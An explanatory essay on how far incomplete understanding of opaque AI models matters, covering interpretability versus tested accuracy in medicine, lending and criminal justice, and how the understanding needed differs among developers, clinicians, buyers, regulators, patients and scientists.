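# Whether, and for Whom, Incomplete Understanding of AI Models Matters

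## What is not understood about AI models?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a typed question, into an output, such as a label, a risk score or a written answer. For most current models, an automatic procedure called training derives the rules that connect input to output from examples, so programmers do not write them. The result is usually a large collection of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Banks, employers and courts nevertheless use models to approve credit, filter job applicants and estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Millions of people use them to write text and computer code.

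People can observe the outputs of an opaque model, or black box, but cannot follow how it produces them. They can usually answer some questions about the model's behaviour but not others, which is what incomplete understanding means here. For example, its developers may know its error rate precisely without knowing why it made a particular error.

### How training produces a model

A small network that reads handwritten digits, a standard student exercise, has all the parts that matter here. Each input is a scanned image of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 numbers, one for the shade of each pixel. Those numbers feed a middle layer of 30 units called neurons, which feeds ten output neurons, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The network's answer is the digit whose output neuron has the highest value.

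Every connection between two neurons has a number attached to it, a weight, which fixes how strongly one neuron's value counts in the next. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by its weight, adds up the products together with a constant called a bias, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. The philosopher Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes a layered network as a single formula, which for one middle layer comes to:

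f(x) = σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

Here x is the image, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are the biases, and σ is the fixed function. A common choice for σ is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The digit network has 23,820 weights and 40 biases.

Training sets these weights, which start out random. Software runs the network on tens of thousands of images for which people have already recorded the correct digit, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error. It then adjusts every weight a little in the better direction and repeats the process many thousands of times. After a few minutes on an ordinary computer, the network can label about 95 in 100 unfamiliar images correctly, although no one has entered any description of the digits,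 such as that an 8 has two loops.

The makers of the network chose the examples, the number of neurons, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights, and they can print out all 23,860 numbers. But they have no translation of those numbers into terms such as loops and strokes. Training did not require one, because it keeps whatever adjustments lower the error, whether or not a person could make sense of them.

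Developers use the same kind of process, on a far larger scale, to make general-purpose models, which can write prose, answer questions and produce code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer.

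Developers know how they train a model, but they understand much less about how the resulting model works. In ordinary software, a feature such as the tip button in a food-delivery app exists because a programmer put it there. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes this comparison in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that when a model summarises a financial document, its makers have no precise idea "why it chooses certain words over others", and he borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Anthropic has some interest in stressing the problem because it promotes interpretability research as one of its strengths, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also concluded that developers of general-purpose models understand little about how these operate internally. Mechanistic interpretability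 research tries to work out the computations inside a trained network.

### Opacity and secrecy

People also call a model a black box when someone understands it but won't disclose how it works. *How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical training, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms themselves. These sources call for different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's lack of training, but neither can provide an explanation of a model that its own engineers don't have.

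A model can be hard to understand because it is secret or because it is complex. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts consult in bail and parole decisions, scores how likely a person is to be arrested again after release. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) classifies it as a black box only because it is proprietary. Experts designed it by hand from surveys, and judging from its documentation, she thinks anyone could follow it if the company published it. By contrast, anyone can download all the weights of an open-weight model, but the reasons for any given answer remain as obscure to them as to the developer.

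Both conditions often apply to advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most of these models, and know least about those used only inside the companies. From here on, "opaque" refers to models that people cannot follow even with full access.

### Five questions about one model

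"Do we understand this model?" runs together at least five questions:

1. What does the model do on cases whose right answer people already know?
2. What will it do on new cases?
3. Which parts of an input drove a particular output?
4. What computation turned that input into that output?
5. Does the pattern that the model uses reflect a cause in the world?

The digit network's performance on known cases is easy to measure. Its developers use a held-out test, in which they run the network on 10,000 images that were collected in the same way as the training data but kept out of training, and count the mistakes. Keeping data back matters because a network can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which researchers attached random labels to training examples. Large networks learned to reproduce the labels without error, though there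 was no pattern to find. When given real labels, the same kind of network also did well on unfamiliar examples. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned anything of general use, which developers can find out only by testing it on fresh examples.

How the network will do on new cases is harder to know, because "new" can mean several things. The 10,000 test images came from 250 people who had contributed nothing to the training set, but like the people who supplied the training images, they were a mixture of US Census Bureau employees and American high school students. The test didn't measure how well the network would work for a postal service in a country where people put a bar through their sevens. Such a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. External validation checks how a model handles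 such differences by testing it on data from a place, time or population other than the one that supplied the training data. It gives better grounds for confidence than a held-out test, though only about places and populations reasonably like those in the check.

Rudin warns that a medical model's accuracy may fall substantially when a hospital changes its X-ray equipment. The problem is harder with general-purpose models because users can type anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Computer Weekly, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, don't reliably predict on their own how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

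Even when a model's error rate holds steady, it can't be used to predict which cases the model will get wrong. ml4a's *Looking inside neural nets*, a teaching guide, shows some mistakes by a digit-recognition network. The network labelled a 9 as a 4 and a 3 as an 8, both understandable mistakes to a human reader, but it also misread a 3 and a 2 that almost anybody would recognise at once.

One way to investigate why the network got that 2 wrong is to find which pixels drove the output. An engineer can alter the image one pixel at a time and record how the output changes, or calculate the same sensitivities directly and display them as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the greatest influence. This partly answers the question, but the map holds for only one image, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. The map also doesn't show what the network does with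 the pixels it highlights. Rudin reproduces two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

A person can inspect every multiplication that led to the wrong answer, to any number of decimal places, and still understand very little about the computation. The record consists of 23,820 products and their sums, with nothing to show which of them, if any, represent a feature such as a loop at the bottom. One of the 30 middle neurons may respond to loops, or several may detect them together with others that respond to patterns people have no word for. Finding out takes a separate investigation, even for a network small enough to train in minutes.

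Inspecting the weights cannot show whether the pattern reflects a cause. If the students in the training set wrote more sevens than the census employees did, and also used thicker pens, thick lines would be mild evidence for a seven. The network would learn to use line thickness as readily as the digit's shape, and this would improve its score on a held-out test with the same mixture of writers. With other writers, thickness would be no evidence for a seven. An association like this, which holds in the training data but fails under the conditions in which people will use the prediction, is called a spurious correlation. Someone would have to know about the difference in pens to recognise this correlation as spurious.

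### Models that people can read, and explanations after the fact

Researchers often promise to make models "interpretable", but Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word had no agreed meaning. He found that it covered two different aims: transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which means learning more from the model afterwards than its output alone, without trying to follow its mechanism.

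The strictest kind of transparency in Lipton's scheme is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. For the digit network, this would take about 66 hours without sleep, at one multiplication every ten seconds. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, but the limits of human patience leave little room for dispute. Even models with a reputation for clarity stop being simulatable once they grow big enough. These include decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and linear models, which add up weighted factors. A small neural network may therefore be easier to work through than a large decision tree.

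A model has decomposability, a weaker kind of transparency, if each of its parts makes sense by itself. For example, a number might be the weight on blood pressure, or a branch might hold the patients over 60. Lipton also cautions that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who sees only a positive weight could conclude that vaccines cause flu. Transparency can also apply to the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but they had no comparable guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote.

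An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that people can follow how it reaches its output. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, and on that data they did about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

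A post hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Examples include saliency maps, lists of similar past cases, simple models that imitate the opaque one near a single case, and sentences that a second model generates. Post hoc explanations are attractive because they let developers keep whatever accuracy the opaque model offers. Lipton adds that humans are interpretable only in this way. Nobody can inspect the workings of a doctor's brain, and how she reaches a diagnosis may differ from how she later justifies it. Her explanations are still useful, and patients and colleagues act on them.

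The danger with explanations of a model's output is that they can also sound right when they are wrong. A faithful explanation describes what actually drove the output. Rudin argues that post hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful, because one that matched the original model everywhere would be the original model, and people could then discard the black box and keep the explanation. This argument is persuasive against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but less persuasive against modest ones. For example, "Blanking out the bottom row of pixels did not change this answer" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the digit network.

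### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Rudin also distinguishes between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works. Her three-rule model is fully understood, and anyone can trace any of its predictions in seconds. But its rule about people with more than three prior offences does not explain why they are arrested more often. They may commit more crimes, police may watch them more closely, or poverty may be a cause of both the earlier offences and the new arrest. A city that wanted to reduce arrests would need to know the reason, but the model shows only the association.

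Models trained on examples learn associations, and Lipton points out that an unobserved factor may always be causing both of the associated things. Some associations do reflect a cause. For example, a simple statistical model can find the link between smoking and lung cancer. Scientists use such models to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means, such as experiments.

Understanding a subject does not guarantee understanding a model trained on it. A radiologist may know exactly how pneumonia clouds a lung but not know whether a network that labels X-rays responds to the clouding.

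## When is tested performance enough without an explanation?

For some uses, it is enough to know how well a model performs in tests. A hospital that wants to use a network to read chest X-rays can count the network's errors on past cases and compare the count with its staff's. This test doesn't require finding out whether the network responds to the clouding of a lung.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, say people can do without an explanation under either of two conditions. Either unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or researchers have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real applications, that people trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Their examples are programs that place advertisements, sort letters by postcode and keep aircraft from colliding. A badly placed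 advertisement harms almost nobody, but a collision-avoidance failure could kill hundreds of people, so a collision-avoidance system can qualify only through its testing.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations become useful when the people who set a problem have left something out of it, because an explanation gives a person the chance to notice what the test score omits. They call this kind of omission incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can calculate how far off it is likely to be. Incompleteness leaves an error that nobody has quantified. For example, a clinical system may choose treatments that control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to them. It could still get excellent test results, because the test also measures only cholesterol. Doshi-Velez and Kim also see incompleteness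 when a task is too varied for anyone to list every way it could fail, and when people want a fair decision but cannot fully define fairness.

Their second condition leaves open how much study and validation is enough. Philosophers and doctors have debated this mostly in medicine, where errors can cause serious harm and knowledge is incomplete.

### The argument from medicine

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, made the best-known case for putting tested accuracy first. He argues against the demand that an expert adviser, human or machine, should be able to justify its advice from sound principles. Structural engineers can meet this demand. They know which loads a bridge must carry and how its materials behave, so their explanation of a design is also good evidence that the bridge will stand.

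Medicine rarely has causal knowledge of that quality. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Doctors prescribed both drugs on evidence that they helped, which was much firmer than any explanation of why.

London next argues that plausible theories have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast along with underlying muscle and nearby lymph nodes, because they believed removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. Researchers also had reasons to expect that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped a large trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancers and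 more of them died.

Doctors' judgements are often opaque too. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a trial, the doctor adjusts the treatment in ways she may not be able to explain, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust it differently. A model at least gives the same kind of output every time, so people can measure its accuracy and improve it.

London concludes that where causes are poorly understood, a model's accuracy compared with the available alternatives should be a central concern. A less accurate model leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for needless tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that some other benefit makes up for these harms. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reject his conclusion but accept that the comparison with drugs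 is a strong argument against banning opaque systems outright. They also report some support for his view that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about why. In a study with citizens' juries, participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

London wants regulators to approve models for particular uses, as they approve drugs for particular conditions, so a good score alone wouldn't justify using a model. Developers would state which decision the model is for, test it on data from varied settings, find out where it becomes inaccurate, and compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals would use it only for the validated purpose and keep checking it. For example, a model might accurately predict who will die of pneumonia under normal care, and so rate asthma patients as low-risk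 because they get intensive treatment. It wouldn't be approved for deciding who can go without that treatment.

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, argues in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that "judicious testing should be enough" for AI models, because doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work. He makes an exception for automated systems that deny people things like jobs, bail or loans, where he wants the law to require a causal explanation.

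Shah's best example is a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 24 hours. If it was right on nine of the last ten occasions, a doctor knows enough to call the family. One such model relied partly on whether a priest had visited, and a doctor given that explanation might ignore an accurate warning. Tested performance is enough here because the family needs the call whatever the patient is dying of. A doctor looking for patients whom treatment could still save would get little help from a warning that comes only after a priest has visited.

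### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

London's argument concerns what hospitals should do. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what justifies a doctor in believing an opaque model's output. They defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a result if a reliable computational process produced it, whether or not they can follow the process.

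They imagine a system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. The staff have good reason to believe that a dose is right if dose-AI gives trustworthy results most of the time. A run of correct doses could still be luck, so the definition compares two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that was lucky so far)

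The staff therefore need evidence about the process as well as its record. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds, which they call reliability indicators. Developers can check outputs against known solutions and experimental data, vary the model's assumptions to see whether a result holds, look at how similar methods have performed, and draw on the judgement of field experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on transparency. Suppose a second program displays the variables behind an opaque model's answer. A doctor can't follow this program either, so she needs grounds to trust it before she can believe the display, and those grounds have to come from testing. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to an inherently interpretable model such as Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, because people can read the rules without a second program.

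Even a justified belief in an algorithm's prediction does not settle what to do. An algorithm may reliably detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can accept the prediction and say they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result, and that doctors and patients still have to weigh the options.

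Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that reliability means more than accuracy. His example is a network that computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original score was not simply due to memorising. Durán still thinks the network's label gives nobody grounds to believe that a person is a criminal. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and a face is not evidence of either.

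Durán now sorts the indicators into three groups: technical performance, connection with established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. The face classifier does well only on technical performance, so reliabilism doesn't have to endorse it. But this approach requires people who assess a model to understand its subject well enough to say whether the prediction makes scientific sense, even if they don't understand how the model works. Lithium would also have done badly on connection with established knowledge for decades, while doing well in trials. Durán can allow for this because he treats no single indicator as decisive, but he admits that he can't fully explain how to weigh them when they conflict.

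Whether tested performance is enough is still disputed. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports the reliabilist view that establishing a black box's reliability doesn't require understanding how it works. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) holds that a clinician needs sufficient reason to believe that a system is trustworthy, and that opacity directly undermines this. The two positions are partly about different people, since good evidence of reliability may exist in a validation report that the treating doctor has never read. If she has read it, the report gives her some reassurance, even though the model's opacity removes another source of it.

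A specialist faces a harder decision when the model recommends a different treatment from the one she would choose and she cannot question it about its reasons. Reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects that often nobody knows whether the specialist or the model is more reliable. The model may do better than doctors across the whole population but worse in the local community or for patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. Good average performance can therefore be enough to justify buying the model but not enough for the specialist to decide whether to follow it for a particular patient.

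### What a drug trial establishes

The comparison with aspirin and lithium depends on how a model was tested. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive a treatment. If the groups are large, they will be much alike in age, severity of illness and everything else, including factors nobody measured. A clear difference in how they fare is therefore very probably an effect of the treatment, and researchers can establish this without knowing the mechanism.

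A held-out test measures how often a model's outputs match the recorded answers for patients who have already received care; it doesn't compare two ways of treating people. A model might find 95% of the tumours in a set of stored scans and still not help patients, because their doctors were already finding those tumours or because the additional ones would never have made anyone ill. Hatherley and co-authors quote the philosopher Thomas Grote, who points out that we can't infer better outcomes for patients from greater diagnostic accuracy. In 2023 they added that evidence of such benefits was lacking even for the most accurate medical systems.

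A model tested only on held-out data is therefore more like a promising compound than an approved drug. London notes that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. His argument fully applies only to models that have passed the comparative trials he asks for, and even these trials reveal little about failures too rare to occur among enrolled patients.

A trial's result may also stop applying when circumstances change. This happens with drugs, since patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trial, but a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to patients' biology. Hatherley describes a hospital whose new records software stores the same facts in a different format, which a diagnostic model may misread. The population can also change, for instance when wealthier people move into a poor neighbourhood and bring different patterns of disease.

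His third example is a celebrity's diagnosis with a rare condition, which prompts many more people to seek tests. A hypothetical model detects 90% of people with the condition and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. If 100 of every 1,000 people tested are ill, it flags 90 ill people and 90 healthy ones, so half of its alarms are correct. If many more healthy people then get tested and only 10 of every 1,000 are ill, it flags 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones. About 8% of its alarms are now correct, although the model and both of its error rates have not changed.

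Watson for Oncology was an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Durán reports that when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark adopted it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. He takes this as a sign that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another, though he also cites reports that IBM overstated many of its claims for the system. External validation at each new site would be the obvious precaution.

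Developers often respond to distribution shift by retraining a model on newer data, but the retrained model may behave differently from the one people tested. This is another problem for the analogy with aspirin, since a tablet is the same substance as the one in the trial. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters identical facts about two similar patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets different diagnoses. This could also happen on the same day at two hospitals that update their copies separately. The newer version may be worse, because adding data sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy or its accuracy for the group it already serves worst.

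An update can also disrupt users' sense of when to rely on the model, which they learn from experience. Experiments that Hatherley cites found that the joint performance of people and model can drop sharply after an update until users have learned again. He calls users' inability to understand how or why an update changed a system's behaviour "update opacity". A hospital can avoid the problem by keeping the tested version, but that version will gradually suit its patients less well as the patient population changes. Otherwise the hospital has to test again after each update, and a randomised trial may take longer than the interval between updates.

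### Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

London's warning about lethal prejudice matters only if interpretable models are less accurate. The United States defence research agency DARPA asserted in 2016 that accuracy and explainability were inherently in tension, and illustrated this with a graph on which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, and points out that the graph shows no data and has no units on its axes.

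Some of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included engineers' free-text notes and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by examining what a model had learned, finding mistakes in the data and retraining. Their most accurate models were simple ones built from a few meaningful factors.

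A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO gave a similar result. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and one that Rudin helped to build won a prize.

Interpretable models are harder to find, because an algorithm must search for one that is both accurate and short. In Rudin's formulation, it looks for the model that makes this sum as small as possible:

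share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

Size might be the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each one. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list of rules could take longer than the age of the universe even for a fairly small dataset, but mathematical shortcuts let her group's software find the best list for the Florida arrest data in under a minute.

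Rudin also gives a reason to expect that such models often exist. A limited dataset usually permits many different models with nearly the same accuracy, a collection she calls a Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the collection, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. She presents this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists for any particular problem.

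Her case is strongest for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of missed payments. She accepts that the choice of algorithm makes a real difference with raw data such as pixels or sound recordings. Still, her colleagues have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical heads or feathers from the training images, and these were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But much of this evidence comes from her own group, and building such models takes more expertise and computing time. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that it can be hard to make transparent models as accurate as black boxes.

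Complexity can also reduce accuracy after a model has passed its tests. People enter the 130 or more factors behind each COMPAS score by hand. If they get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake. Testers who use carefully checked data won't see the effect of these errors.

Rudin suggests that organisations introducing black boxes should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. London would have no reason to object, since he opposes preferring simpler models only when it leaves patients worse off. If the two models were equally accurate, his argument would give a hospital no grounds for choosing the opaque one. If the opaque model were three percentage points more accurate, the hospital would have to decide whether interpretability justified giving up that accuracy.

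### Advice that doctors do not follow

Hatherley and co-authors argue that the less accurate model may sometimes be better for patients, even when the difference in accuracy is real. A diagnostic model usually advises a doctor, so its effect on patients depends on what the doctor does with the advice. They point to research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. People are more prone to this when they are experts in the field, when they have seen the algorithm make even a minor mistake, and when they find it opaque. All three will often be true of a specialist using an opaque diagnostic model.

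An invented example shows how this could reverse the ranking of two models. In it, 10,000 patients have a disease, and doctors working alone detect it in 80% of them. The doctors follow the opaque model's advice half the time and the interpretable model's advice 90% of the time. When they reject the advice, they do as well as they would have alone.

| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
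| Patients the model would detect | 92% | 89% |
| How often doctors follow it | 50% | 90% |
| Patients detected in practice | 8,600 | 8,810 |
| Patients detected if doctors always followed it | 9,200 | 8,900 |

With the opaque model, doctors detect 92% of the 5,000 patients for whom they follow its advice and 80% of the other 5,000, for a total of 8,600. With the interpretable model, they detect 89% of 9,000 and 80% of 1,000, for a total of 8,810. In general, the share detected is d + r(m − d), where d is the doctors' own rate, m is the model's rate and r is the share of patients for whom they follow its advice. The opaque model raises the doctors' rate by 6 percentage points out of a possible 12, and the interpretable model raises it by 8.1 out of a possible 9.

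The result depends heavily on r. If doctors followed the opaque model more than 67.5% of the time, it would again be the better choice. Someone who agrees with London could therefore argue that the hospital should encourage its doctors to follow the opaque model, for instance by training them with it and showing them its record, instead of buying a model that misses more disease. Hatherley and co-authors reply that a widespread preference for interpretable models gives designers a reason to build them, even if it is only a prejudice. They also think the preference may be justified, because some doctors want a system mainly to draw their attention to a suspicious area of an image, which they will then judge for themselves. For that purpose, knowing why the system picked out the area may be more useful than a few points of accuracy.

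The example also assumes that doctors are as likely to reject good advice as bad. Suppose instead that the interpretable model would have missed all 1,000 patients for whom doctors overrule it, and that doctors still detect 80% of them. The total rises to 9,700, well above what either the doctors or the model would detect alone. If doctors overrule the model only where it was right, the total drops to 8,700. The gap between these totals is 1,000 patients, compared with 210 between the two models in the table. The real total depends on whether doctors can recognise the model's mistakes. The example leaves out healthy patients whom a model wrongly flags, and doctors' skill in rejecting bad advice would matter for them too.

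Researchers can test a doctor and a model together as a single process. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends computational reliabilism in this way by treating complementarity, the ability of a person and a system to do better together than either does alone, as one indicator that their joint output is reliable. A trial that randomly assigned clinics to one model or the other would measure how well doctors and each model work together for patients, since the results would include the effects of advice that doctors ignored. London and his critics could both accept the outcome of such a trial, but they disagree about which model a hospital should choose before anyone has run one.

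## How does the understanding needed depend on who asks and why?

A trial comparing two diagnostic models would help a hospital decide which one to buy. It wouldn't show an engineer why the better model still misses so many patients on one ward, or show one of those patients whether the model had used somebody else's blood test. All three might say they want to understand the model, but they need different facts about it. The claim "we understand this model" is incomplete until the speaker adds who understands it and for what purpose.

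### Interpretable to whom?

*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) takes its title from a common complaint among people who build medical models, that doctors will refuse to act on a network's answer without an explanation, even if the answer is right. Lipton thought the discomfort behind it was well founded but the complaint was too vague to guide research. He wanted researchers to find out what doctors won't accept, what they want, whether their demands are reasonable and whether any method could meet them. In his experience, few had asked. A programmer can build a classifier for ripe and unripe fruit without studying the produce industry because the task is already clear, but nobody had agreed on what an explanation for a doctor should achieve.

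Some demands for an explanation are impossible to meet. A loan applicant might object that a model doesn't know what a loan is, and want an explanation that proves it does. Lipton points out that no interpretation technique could provide this for a model that has only learned to match examples to outcomes. A bank that knew only that customers "want an explanation" might spend months building a display of influential factors that doesn't address the objection.

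What counts as interpretable also depends on what the questioner wants to know. In Lipton's comparison, a linear model is simpler than a person, but a person is better at describing the circumstances behind a decision.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Richard Tomsett and co-authors, 2018) lists the roles people can have in relation to a model. For a bank's loan model, the team that built it are the creators, the clerk who enters applications is the operator, and the manager who decides what to do with the score is the executor. The applicant is the decision-subject, past customers whose records trained the model are data-subjects, and an auditor is an examiner. One person can have several roles. The list is useful partly because it includes people a bank might forget, such as the past customers, who may care about their privacy even if the model never scores them.

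In a framework published in 2019, the philosopher Carlos Zednik linked these roles to different kinds of question. An operator may need to know only what the model does. An applicant asks why it gave her a low score, and a good answer refers to facts about her, such as missed payments. A developer who has to repair the model asks how it computes the score and where in the network to intervene. A diagram of the relevant neurons could answer the developer's questions well but be useless to the applicant.

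Roles are only a rough guide to what people already know. In 2021, Harini Suresh and co-authors proposed describing people's knowledge separately from their roles. They distinguished knowledge gained through formal study, through use and through personal experience. Each kind may concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider setting. For example, a patient who has had diabetes for 20 years may know nothing about neural networks. But she may see at once that the insulin doses recorded as missed were the ones nurses gave her in hospital, even if a doctor new to the ward does not notice.

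Suresh and co-authors also thought that people's goals often cut across their roles. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) report in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* that Suresh and co-authors also argued that people with formal technical knowledge tend both to design the explanations and to hold positions of power. If these experts don't involve anyone else, they are likely to produce explanations that suit themselves.

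### Writing understanding down as a requirement

Engineers usually write down how fast or accurate a system must be before they build it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) proposes doing the same for human understanding. The requirement states who should understand what, how deeply, and what evidence would show that they do. It also records the reason for wanting this understanding, the help the person may use, the budget, and who may revise the requirement and when.

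A hospital might use a model that predicts from blood tests, prescriptions and vital signs which patients will develop kidney failure within 48 hours. A doctor on night duty needs to understand what an alert means and when to doubt it. She should recognise patients unlike those the model was tested on, but she doesn't need to know how it computes its score. To check her understanding, the hospital could show her ten past alerts, three of them for kinds of patient the model wasn't tested on, and ask her to pick out those three and explain her choices. She would be allowed to use a one-page summary of the model's tests. She would repeat the exercise when the model changes or when she moves to a ward with different patients.

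The lists of roles and questions provide no evidence that people have attained the understanding they need. A hospital could write separate explanations for each audience and never find out whether anyone had understood them. Zhong (2026) likewise says in *GFGE* that making information visible doesn't settle whether a recipient understands it, which is an empirical question.

Asking recipients whether they understand is only a partial solution. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents questionnaires, developed with a sample of 1,440 people, that measure how well people think they understand the facts that go into a model. In its example, a bank explains that it refused a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean many things.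 The questionnaires could help a designer choose clearer inputs, but Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge that they measure perceived understanding. An applicant who confidently takes "character" to mean honesty, when the bank means years at the same address, would get a high score. An exercise like the doctor's ten alerts would be more likely to expose the mistake.

Zhu and colleagues also distinguish a lack of evidence from a lack of understanding. If nobody knows why the kidney model gives so many alerts for patients on a certain drug, better teaching won't help the doctor, and somebody has to investigate. If the developers do know, she may only need a clearer explanation. Zhu and colleagues add that the recipient's needs determine how much detail is enough, but not what is true. A simplified explanation that satisfies the doctor may still be false.

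Only two hypothetical cases support their proposal. These illustrate how a design might work but don't show that anyone would learn more. They also warn that assessors may mistake rehearsed answers for understanding. The time required is another difficulty. If the exercise took 15 minutes and the hospital had 600 doctors, each model update would take up 150 hours of their time. The hospital might reasonably decide to train only the doctors who receive the alerts, or to delegate the judgement to a few specialists. Zhu and colleagues allow for delegation and don't expect every system to serve every audience.

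### One hospital model and six audiences

The same kidney model raises different questions for the people who build, use, buy, license, study and receive treatment influenced by it.

| Audience | Question | Evidence that would answer it | What can stay unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model miss so many patients after surgery? | Error counts for different kinds of patient, tests that change one input at a time and, if these fail, a study of the network's computation | Computations that play no part in the fault |
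| Clinician | Should I act on this alert for this patient? | How often such alerts are right for similar patients, and a faithful account of which measurements raised the score, if one exists | Individual weights and the details of training |
| Hospital buyer | Will fewer of our patients develop kidney failure if we use it? | A comparative trial, external validation on the hospital's own records, and the number of false alarms | The reasons for any single alert |
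| Regulator | Is it safe and effective for its stated use? | Trial results for different groups of patients, and a plan for monitoring the model and testing updates | Most of the computation, if the tests cover the stated use |
| Patient | How did it affect my treatment, and were its facts about me right? | A plain account of the alert and the doctor's response, and a copy of the inputs that she can check | The network's design and most statistics about other patients |
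| Scientist | Has it found an early sign of kidney failure that medicine doesn't know about? | A description of the pattern that other researchers can test, and experiments on whether it reflects a cause | Computations unrelated to the pattern |

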